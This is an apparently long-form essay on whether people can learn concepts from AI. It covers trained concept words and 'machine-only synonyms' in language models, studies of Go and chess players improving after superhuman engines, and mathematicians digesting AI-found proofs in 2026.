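For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 778 words, and the training examples for long answers averaged 1,512. The new word closed 36% of this gap, which works out to an average of about 1,040 words.

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check its replies, they ran a plug-in test, replacing the word in the prompt with Gemma's synonym or description and measuring how much of the gap this closed. A figure above 100% means the answers showed the concept more strongly than the training examples did.

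| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well, given that Gemma had seen only examples of each concept and no definitions. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write them by condensing Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word into one instruction. Gemma was also asked to answer in the style of the new word, so Gemini may have worked out some concepts from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

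The plug-in test also measures only the effect that the researchers chose to score. The description for wrong answers includes instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Following these instructions makes answers wrong, but the score doesn't measure whether they are wrong in the same way as answers produced with the trained word.

Five more complex concepts came from a collection called AxBench, and the new words worked about as well as the training examples on four of them. One concept was islands, and a training answer to a question about promotion describes being surrounded by water, unable to reach "the promotion mainland". Every concept in AxBench already had an English description, which Hewitt and colleagues used to generate the training examples.

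The researchers also trained a word for answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference answer. The definition is easy to understand, but few people could recognise such answers by reading them. With the word, Gemma produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This is good evidence that a new word can convey something to a machine that people would struggle to describe. However, the experiment used the word only to control Gemma, so it did not help people understand what these answers have in common.

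### A synonym that only machines understand

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that they had trained on single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They first took this for a failure, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work. But when they asked Gemma to give "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to four. According to the post, asking for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" fits the trained word better than the researchers' own label.

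Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They found others with weaker effects, such as "unrivaled", which tended to make answers more flattering. Some words that an English speaker would naturally choose did nothing useful. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for the word that meant long answers, but asking for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter.

The plug-in test is a good test of whether a phrase controls a model, but a phrase that passes may explain nothing to people, and an informative description may fail. For example, the test scores "lack" above "detailed", although "detailed" is much more helpful to a human reader.

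People could still learn what "lack" means for Gemma. After a few examples, most would predict that a lack answer will be curt, because they already have the concept of curtness and only the label is new. If a machine-only synonym stood for a concept that no person had, people could type it and see the result, but they would depend on the machine to apply the concept, like the chess player who defers to a network about K.

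### Words that work without a good definition

Most later studies also used new words to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), for example, investigates whether new tokens can give a model new skills without changing its other parameters. Some also tested how well a model understands the words that control it.

Park and colleagues trained one word for short answers and another, "~kidmode", for answers that suit schoolchildren. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. English did better than "~kidmode", closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2%. When the researchers asked Mistral about "~kidmode", it sometimes produced made-up words such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write "~kidmode", in which case a strange word from a model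 may only be a garbled name for a familiar idea.

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a token to stand for hallucination, a language model's habit of making up false statements. They trained it on written definitions instead of examples. They then told the model not to produce whatever the token meant and asked it 1,000 factual questions. False answers fell from 28.7% to 21.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got right fell slightly, from 47% to 45%, so the token didn't make the model better at declining the questions it would have answered wrongly. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" instead of the token had much the same effect.

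In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) wanted to attach harmful behaviour to a new word that developers could later remove. In pilot trials, they tested whether models could use such words to recognise a concept in new cases and to say which of two answers showed more of it. Words trained only with requests of the form "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 trials, while words trained with questions about cases nearly always passed. The trials covered only small models and three concepts, but the failures suggest that a word can control a model's behaviour before the model can use it to sort cases.

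A model that sorts examples well may still define the word badly. With the better training, three larger models recognised and compared examples of reckless sports advice with more than 90% accuracy. Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times for the word's meaning or a synonym. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", with an occasional "risky" or "careless". Gemma answered "understand" and "lied", and OLMo answered "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained token.

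*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related problem with systems that describe a network's internal activity in English. Their designers test a description by checking whether the activity can be reconstructed from it. A successful reconstruction shows that the description identifies the right internal state, but not that it is correct about what the state does. Similarly, you may be able to find someone in a crowd by the colour of their shirt while knowing little else about them.

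### Learning a concept through conversation

A model's first definition matters less if the learner can ask for examples and point out what they don't understand. Kim and colleagues suggest combining new words with the conversational teaching they call agentic interpretability. They imagine a talking chess program with a word, "super_chess_37", for one of its own concepts. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slower manoeuvres, the program would design puzzles to suit them. The player would learn the word through use, which might work even if nobody could define it.

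They concede that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. A person might therefore have to help the model work out its own concept by asking what it would do in invented cases. This seems better than asking for a definition, because the person can then check the model's explanation against its behaviour in those cases.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the result depends on the path each conversation takes, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or find out what caused an improvement. It also warns that a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues had anticipated much of this, and suggest that the model write a summary at the end for other people to criticise, and that researchers use language models in place of human learners during development.

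Using models as stand-ins for human learners would save money, but the word "lack" shows why the results could mislead. A model that already responds to another model's odd vocabulary would appear to learn well, and researchers might conclude that a lesson works when no person could follow it.

An experiment in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this concern. A GPT model described pictures of invented flags, and 15 people tried to pick the right flag out of ten. They succeeded 85% of the time when the description was five words of ordinary language, 31% when it was five words of the model's own covert language, and 43% when it was a single word meant to be efficient. Another GPT model did better than the people in all three conditions.

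The participants had no lessons in the model's language, so their scores measure only how much a newcomer can guess. The experiments with trained words didn't teach any of those words to people either, and Kim and colleagues describe their chess lesson only as a proposal.

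## What Go and chess records show since superhuman engines

Go professionals have been learning from machines for far longer than the participants in any experiment. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Tournament rules forbid players from consulting a program during a game, so their moves depend on what they learned beforehand. Complete records of professional games go back decades, so researchers can compare play before and after programs overtook people in 2016. But the players chose whether and how to study with a program, and the records don't include the reasons for their moves.

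### Sixty-six flat years and then a rise

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human, choose a move of its own and estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves:

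quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. The average quality of players' moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

A game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move at which it stopped matching any earlier game in the database. A game that became new at move 10 scores 50, and one that did so at move 25 scores 35. Scores had fallen slowly for decades, because a growing database makes it harder to play something new early on, but they jumped after 2016 and 2017.

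The novel moves also got better. This table compares the average quality of moves with that of familiar moves played before superhuman programs, adjusting for the player and how far into the game the move came.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Go professionals' novel moves used to be about 0.6 percentage points worse than familiar ones, and are now about 0.1 points worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves had become better than familiar ones, but by these figures they are still slightly worse.

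Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon convention and explore, and that exploring improved their play. Players may instead have found and checked the new moves with a program at home, then played them in tournaments. To test this, the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games to the database, as if it had played them just before 2016, and novelty still rose. This test is weak because, at 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves make only 10,000 games, and there are so many possible openings that these games would include few of the ones a professional might have prepared.

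### Memorised corners on unfamiliar boards

Shin and colleagues concluded that memorising a program's moves could not fully explain players' improvement, because memorisation would help only where players could repeat those moves. When they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games have become new by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence should run out.

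A competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale rejects all three tests in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* Go players memorise *joseki*, sequences for a single corner or side, rather than whole boards, and early in the game the corners hardly affect one another. Someone who knows 20 sequences for each corner can produce 160,000 different boards from memory. The blogger shows a practice game in which the whole-board position was new at move 7, yet through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Players can also depart from the program's top choice without leaving what they know, since ten or more early moves are often about equally good and experts have studied replies to many of them.

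This objection to the tests is convincing because even a gain at move 50 can come from memory. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes a July 2026 game in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, followed a corner sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, though few sequences are that long.

The blogger also draws a stronger conclusion, that professionals have gained little or no understanding. A typical game lasts about 240 moves, and the most important decisions come after move 60. An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), had found no improvement after move 60, which is why the later study stopped there. The blogger infers that players copy the programs' openings without understanding them well enough to play better afterwards.

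This inference is less secure, because win rates are a poor measure of late mistakes. White receives bonus points for moving second, and on the blogger's computer, reducing the bonus from 7.5 points to 6.5 cuts White's chance of winning from 60% to 44%. A one-point mistake can therefore change the win rate a lot in a close game, but it has almost no effect when one side is far ahead. If players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more of their games should still be close at move 100, and each later mistake will lower their win rate more. Their late scores could then stay flat even if they were making smaller mistakes. A fairer test would score late moves by how many points they lose, which KataGo can also estimate.

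### Who gained from the first public program

AlphaGo won its match in March 2016, but DeepMind did not release the program. The public first got an engine stronger than the best professionals in February 2017, through an update to the program Leela. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studies what happened after that update. It compares each of the first 30 moves in 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 with the best move according to a later program, Leela Zero.

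Before the release, professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's moves. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 31%. Players also made fewer serious errors and more often chose the move the program rated best. Move quality was improving slightly before the release, but it improved about 17 times faster afterwards.

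Professionals at every level benefited, and the less skilled gained most. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used a program, so they used age as a rough proxy, expecting younger players to have used programs more. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Some older players surely used programs too, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

The younger players' moves suggest that at least some of them were copying. Their rate of matching the program's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, or about one extra move every two games. Their rate of matching any of its top five choices rose only 1.8 points more. Part of the change therefore came from playing the program's first choice instead of another move in its top five. Choi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the players learned from the program,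 but players who had grasped a general idea would have less reason to favor the first choice so strongly.

Better practice could also explain much of the improvement. A program is always available, and after each move it shows the player's chance of winning, several good alternatives and the likely replies. Before 2017, professionals relied on books, old games and discussion with one another. Choi and colleagues describe Gaessler and Piezunka's earlier study of chess computers, which reached players in Western Europe from 1977 and Soviet players from 1989. Those machines were weaker than the best humans and presumably contained no advanced concepts for players to learn, but they still helped less skilled players who had few people to train with.

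The timing also suggests that players needed more than to see superhuman moves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that professional play improved about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time the open-source Leela Zero came out. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly finds that observing a program's actions may do little to improve human decisions, while observing its reasoning seems to help. But Go programs show their reasoning as numbers and continuations, with no explanation of why a move is good. A player can use these to work out the idea behind a move, or to memorise every branch of a joseki.

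Players would score higher on all of these measures whether they had copied corner sequences, learned to apply old ideas more accurately, or acquired a new concept. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need test positions where a familiar-looking move is wrong, which the grandmaster study also lacked.

### More tangled boards

Professionals have also changed the kind of position they play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the parts of a board depend on one another. They placed an extra stone on a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. They then built a network of groups of stones and disputed areas, with stronger links between those whose forecasts tended to change together. They defined the position's "tension"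 as the network's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network is connected.

Suppose a board has four groups and every link has a strength of 1. The tension is 1 if the groups form two pairs, each fighting a separate battle, and 3 if every group is linked to every other. In the second case, a player can't settle one fight without affecting the rest.

Tension in top professional games stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level, close to that of strong programs. Amateur games become less tense as the players get stronger, so general improvement would not explain the rise. Cerioli and colleagues believe that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved.

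The dates only partly fit this explanation. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match, when the best Go programs were still far weaker than professionals and players had little reason to imitate them. AI may have contributed more to the later part of the rise, but not necessarily because players understood it. In March 2026 the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo quoted an official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's professional Go body, as saying that fights in the centre had become more common because people can't follow a program's plan all the way. They leave it at some point, and a fight often breaks out there. Cerioli and colleagues found that professional games had moved closer to those of programs mainly because players captured more stones, as one would also expect if more games ended in such fights.

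### Rook pawns and back checkers

Chess players could study the AlphaZero games that DeepMind published and, from 2018, practise with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, but they could never train with AlphaZero itself. In 2019 the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, published *Game Changer*, a book based on thousands of AlphaZero's games. Sadler compared studying the games to finding the secret notebooks of a great player from the past.

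One of the book's themes is the advance of a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. AlphaZero often pushed this pawn towards the enemy king, sometimes as far as the sixth rank, where it takes an escape square from the king and supports an attack. If the attack fails, the pawn may still be useful many moves later, because the king remains short of space. Other themes include active pieces and sacrifices that gain time.

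Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, named AlphaZero as an influence in 2019, and commentators pointed to the rook-pawn advances in his games that year. This is good evidence that AlphaZero affected one very strong player, but its effect on elite chess as a whole is harder to judge. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for pushing his rook's pawns half a century earlier, and by 2019 players could get similar advice from other engines. A rise in such advances would therefore not by itself show that players had learned the idea from AlphaZero. Stronger evidence would be that players increasingly made these advances in positions they had not prepared, and held back where the advance was bad.

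Sadler and Regan could explain these themes in ordinary chess language. Players who learned from the book already knew they could attack with a rook's pawn. They may have learned to recognise more positions where this works, but that is a much smaller step than learning an idea nobody can describe.

Backgammon players had a similar experience in the 1990s. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned mostly by playing against itself. Its moves differed from those of experts for some of the most common opening rolls, including 4-1. For decades, good players had used the 1 to "slot", moving a piece to a valuable point where it stood alone. The opponent could hit it with 15 of the 36 rolls, but if they missed, the player could usually secure the point on the next turn. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which meant using the 1 to separate the two pieces furthest from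 home.

Experts examined the alternative, and most top players switched to it, according to Tesauro's 1995 account of the program. They could test the advice by playing the position out many times with each move and comparing the results. They already had words for both moves. The program corrected their estimate of which move was better, and a player could follow the correction without learning anything else about backgammon.

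### What Go professionals say they understand

AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a type of move Go players already knew. The player places a stone diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, explains in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn to use a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge, and that professionals also study corner sequences that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, came to choose over the human ones.

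Any Go player can understand the claim that a shoulder hit on the fifth line can be good, which corrects a rule about a familiar move. Knowing when it is good is harder, and professionals are modest about what they have learned. Segye Ilbo reports that people can interpret some of the programs' techniques but that many moves remain hard to understand precisely. According to the *Financial News* reporter Jang Min-kwon, Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, told an audience in September 2026 that someone who understands about three of every ten AI moves can be a top-ranked player.

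Lee's figure is an impression, and nobody has tested how many of the moves professionals understand. If it is roughly right, the best players still can't explain most of the moves recommended by the AI they mainly learn from. But Lee also said that their understanding had grown considerably over years of study, and that they had begun to play a human style of Go again. He described the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo as "heaven and earth", said he would now need a handicap against Shin, and attributed this to the progress of AI.

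Teachers worry that students will rely on AI's answers without understanding them. Ryu Dong-wan, a Go professional who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, told the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun in May 2026 that AI is the quickest way to get an answer, but that children who rely on it may stop thinking for themselves. He wants them to learn why a program chooses a move, and fears that otherwise they will be able to solve only problems they have seen before. One 17-year-old trainee, who has studied Go for 14 years, said AI provides model answers but nobody can understand it completely.

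Shin Jin-seo has made a similar distinction about his own play. At an April 2026 event reported by Asia Today, he said that he used to prefer fighting and had tried to play more like the programs, but that players should not give up their own style to do so. Kyunghyang Shinmun quotes him as wanting to play Go that he can explain. If the world's best player still aspires to this, good results don't reliably show how much a player can explain.

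### Beating KataGo with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes this as the first time a human had won an official match against the program under such terms. Shin started each game with two black stones on the board, worth about 18.5 points, and an estimated 99% chance of winning. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards.

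The result was a surprise even though these terms heavily favoured the human. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that KataGo had usually beaten professionals who started with two stones, and had often beaten those who started with three or four. Many experts thought one win would count as success. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* adds that Shin had never beaten a program of this strength in practice with the same handicap.

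KataGo won the first game after opening with a corner approach that the national team's coach, Hong Min-pyo, said he had never seen before, according to Segye Ilbo. Shin Jin-seo led until the middle of the game, then made a mistake and lost after trying to capture a large group in the centre.

In the second game he chose the long corner sequence, which players call the AlphaGo joseki. It settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves and about five minutes, leaving KataGo less room to create complications. Memorising the sequence helped because it spared him decisions he might have got wrong. He played the rest of the game without relying on memory. He had promised to avoid fighting, but he cut KataGo's central stones apart, survived the counterattack and won by 4.5 points.

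Before the third game, he knew a reply to KataGo's likely opening that had led to familiar positions and a high chance of winning. When KataGo played that opening, he thought for almost two and a half minutes and chose a different reply. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that KataGo probably knew the path but he did not, and that he liked his position after the opening. He then played quietly for territory and won by 11.5 points. Nothing in the accounts of the games resembles the known blind spot that has let much weaker players beat Go programs.

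The professional player Park Jung-sang, who was commentating, said a human would have struggled even with three stones without ten years of learning from AI. This is plausible, but no professional from before 2016 ever played KataGo on these terms, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Shin Jin-seo said he could not be confident of regularly beating it with two stones. His choice in the third game is better evidence of understanding than the 53 moves in the second, because he had to judge an unfamiliar position without the program's help. But he was leading by 18.5 points, so he did not need to find the best move.

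## Mathematicians digesting AI proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. Mathematicians who study these proofs can read the whole argument, whereas a Go player who studies KataGo sees strong moves without an argument for them. How experts used the proofs gives some idea of how quickly people can absorb a machine's ideas. The evidence comes from case reports, not experiments. Famous results also attract more and better readers than most, so these cases probably show people learning about as fast as they can.

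### Pairs of points one unit apart

Suppose someone draws n points on a flat sheet and counts the pairs exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives a high count if its spacing is well chosen. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into one unit. Replacing 65 = 5 × 13 with 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But each new prime is larger and requires a larger grid, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the count stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

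An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Grid points behave like numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. In this number system 5 factorises into (2 + i)(2 − i), and pairs of factors like these produce the extra neighbours. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

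In suitable number systems, a prime such as 101 splits into more and more pairs of factors. Each pair multiplies the number of neighbours a point has, while the prime stays the same. The points then have many coordinates, but keeping only two of them places the points in the plane and preserves the unit distances. The number of points, n, grows too, but the neighbours multiply fast enough for the number of unit distances to exceed n by a factor of a fixed power of n. Erdős had thought this impossible.

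The *Remarks*, by nine mathematicians, also shortens the proof. The model's proof used many primes, each only once, and needed a delicate argument to show that there were enough of them. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime used many times would work. The shortened proof is a few pages long, and Victor Wang says a graduate course or two in number theory is enough background to follow it.

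Their version guarantees an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had raised it to 1.014 within a week of OpenAI's announcement on 20 May. The reference list of *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) shows that others were still refining the numbers in June.

Sawin also worked out why the idea fails on a related problem, which asks for the smallest possible number of different distances among n points. The same number systems seem to apply, but a suitable prime p helps only by a factor of 1 + 1/p, or about 1% for a prime near 100. In the original problem, each pair of factors gives a factor of two or more. The smaller gain doesn't make up for the losses from moving to a larger number system. Explaining why a method fails on a related problem takes more understanding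 than following the steps of one proof. None of the tests of chess players or Go professionals required such an explanation.

The experts learned the idea so quickly because they already had the concepts it uses. According to Sawin, replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives the same bound, so nothing suggested that changing systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's counterexample.

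Timothy Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the list might start with "look for a counterexample" and later include a hint to try larger number systems while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the list would be fairly short. By this measure, the model's idea was close to what people already knew. It was a surprising combination of familiar ideas, like many of AlphaZero's plans.

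Thomas Bloom thinks the proof taught mathematicians something about geometry, namely that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they had suspected. But in his view it did not give them the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

### Skipping the sums nobody needs

In October, Anthropic's model Claude overturned two assumptions in computer science. A problem called 3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and another asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and researchers widely assumed that nobody could lower those exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude discovered. For a million numbers, n^1.9992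 is only about 1% smaller than n², but any lower exponent refutes the assumption.

The central step solves problems such as counting the hobbies shared by each selected pair of people, when there are many people and only a few hobbies. Checking the pairs one at a time is slow. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 finds the answers for all pairs at once by calculating intermediate sums that many answers share, but it does so even when most of the answers aren't needed. Claude's algorithm skips the sums that contribute only to unneeded answers. This wouldn't work well with most fast methods of this kind, but an identity in Coppersmith's method has a pattern that makes it possible.

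Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, so they were well prepared to understand why this one worked. They say that they simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, made it easier to follow and derived further consequences. The paper goes well beyond the two original problems, covering, for example, versions with real numbers instead of whole ones and a faster way to compare tree-shaped data such as RNA structures.

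Many of these consequences came from older human work. For years, researchers had shown that a problem was probably hard by finding a way to convert 3SUM or the shortest-paths problem into it. Each conversion also means that anyone who can solve the second problem quickly can solve the first quickly too. Researchers had built this theory to explain their lack of progress, and it therefore let them apply one new algorithm to many problems at once.

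### Seventeen million lines

Experts have found the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis much harder to digest. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured, roughly, that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. The generalised version extends this to the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude, but only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it unreadable.

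Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof by the next day. Other mathematicians ran it independently through several checking programs, in case one had a fault.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge describes replacing it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. But he says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

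*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what others had done by the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) mentions a team that cut it to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page explanation, which three AI systems wrote under his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola had written a 73-page account stating exactly which steps it takes on trust. The company Axiom had extended the method to a still broader version of the hypothesis, though its result so far depends on three published theorems.

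This is a lot of work for ten days, but AI did much of it, so it is weak evidence that people understand the proof. A program can shorten a proof or extend a method without anyone learning why it works. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said four days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

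### True, but nobody knows why

On the same day, mathematicians learned of a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated its 940 pages into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed, and that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Experts could read Masullo's proof, but it did not establish the result, whereas Alpöge's is correct even though nobody has read all of it.

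Mathematicians could settle the truth of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding the proof because they had been able to state the hypothesis since 1859. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the claim written at the top of the file, but people still have to check that it is the claim they care about. They could do this for the Riemann hypothesis because experts know what every term in it means.

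Suppose an AI system instead proved that every "K-number" is even, where K is a concept it had invented. Lean could check this proof just as reliably, but nobody would know what the system had proved until they understood K. They could at least study K's definition, because Lean requires one that can be traced back to basic terms. The pattern K in a chess network has no such definition. Even in mathematics, however, a definition thousands of lines long might not help a reader understand the concept, and in medicine or politics there is usually no proof to check.

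A much shorter example comes from July, when Claude disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a transformation defined by polynomials must be reversible if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. In Claude's counterexample, the determinant is always −2, but the transformation sends three different points to the same place, so it isn't reversible. Anyone who can do the algebra can check this. But Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that mathematicians had been left with the "how" but not the "why". The mathematician Terence Tao then wrote thousands of words making sense of the counterexample, according to Alberto, who writes an AI newsletter.

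A readable explanation may also differ from the argument that the computer checked. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Indian Express reports that a later preprint found the two did not correspond. If that is right, someone could study the paper carefully and still not know why the checked proof works.

### From solving to digesting

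Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, wants mathematicians to value such explanations much more. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and eventually making it part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable, because mathematicians restate the result in its natural form and find the right proof to replace the first one.

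AI has greatly sped up the early stages. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years to translate into a form a computer could check. In September, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into such a form in 11 days. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

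On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error in one had undermined two others. According to The Indian Express, 300 of the remaining 719 main results had Lean proofs. A mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus that human mathematicians cannot understand most of these papers. This is an impression, since hardly anyone can have tried to read most of them. But the papers clearly arrived faster than experts could study them.

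Three days later, in a Caltech lecture called "Math 2.0", Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization" of it was now harming mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding landscape but are not destinations. He said that failed attempts and partial results can teach more than the final solution, and that people may never make those attempts if a machine solves the problem first. The unit distance problem is a mixed example, because decades of human attempts had not led to the new construction, but Tsimerman's and Sawin's knowledge of why the obvious approaches fail helped them explain it.

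Tao had proposed a test of digestion in the spring. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), he says what matters is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The test is demanding because the questions might concern cases that the proof does not mention. Sawin's comments on related problems suggest that he would pass it for the unit distance proof. By his own account, Alpöge could not yet have passed it for parts of the Riemann proof when he announced the proof.

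Better writing would help mathematicians digest AI proofs. Tao finds that AI systems often explain trivial steps at length and the most interesting ones too briefly. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called another of Alpöge's papers with Claude, nearly 100 pages long, "so poorly written". But Tao also warns against too much polish. When people write proofs, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies. A perfectly smooth proof lacks these signs, so it may be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read.

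### Who will write the definitions?

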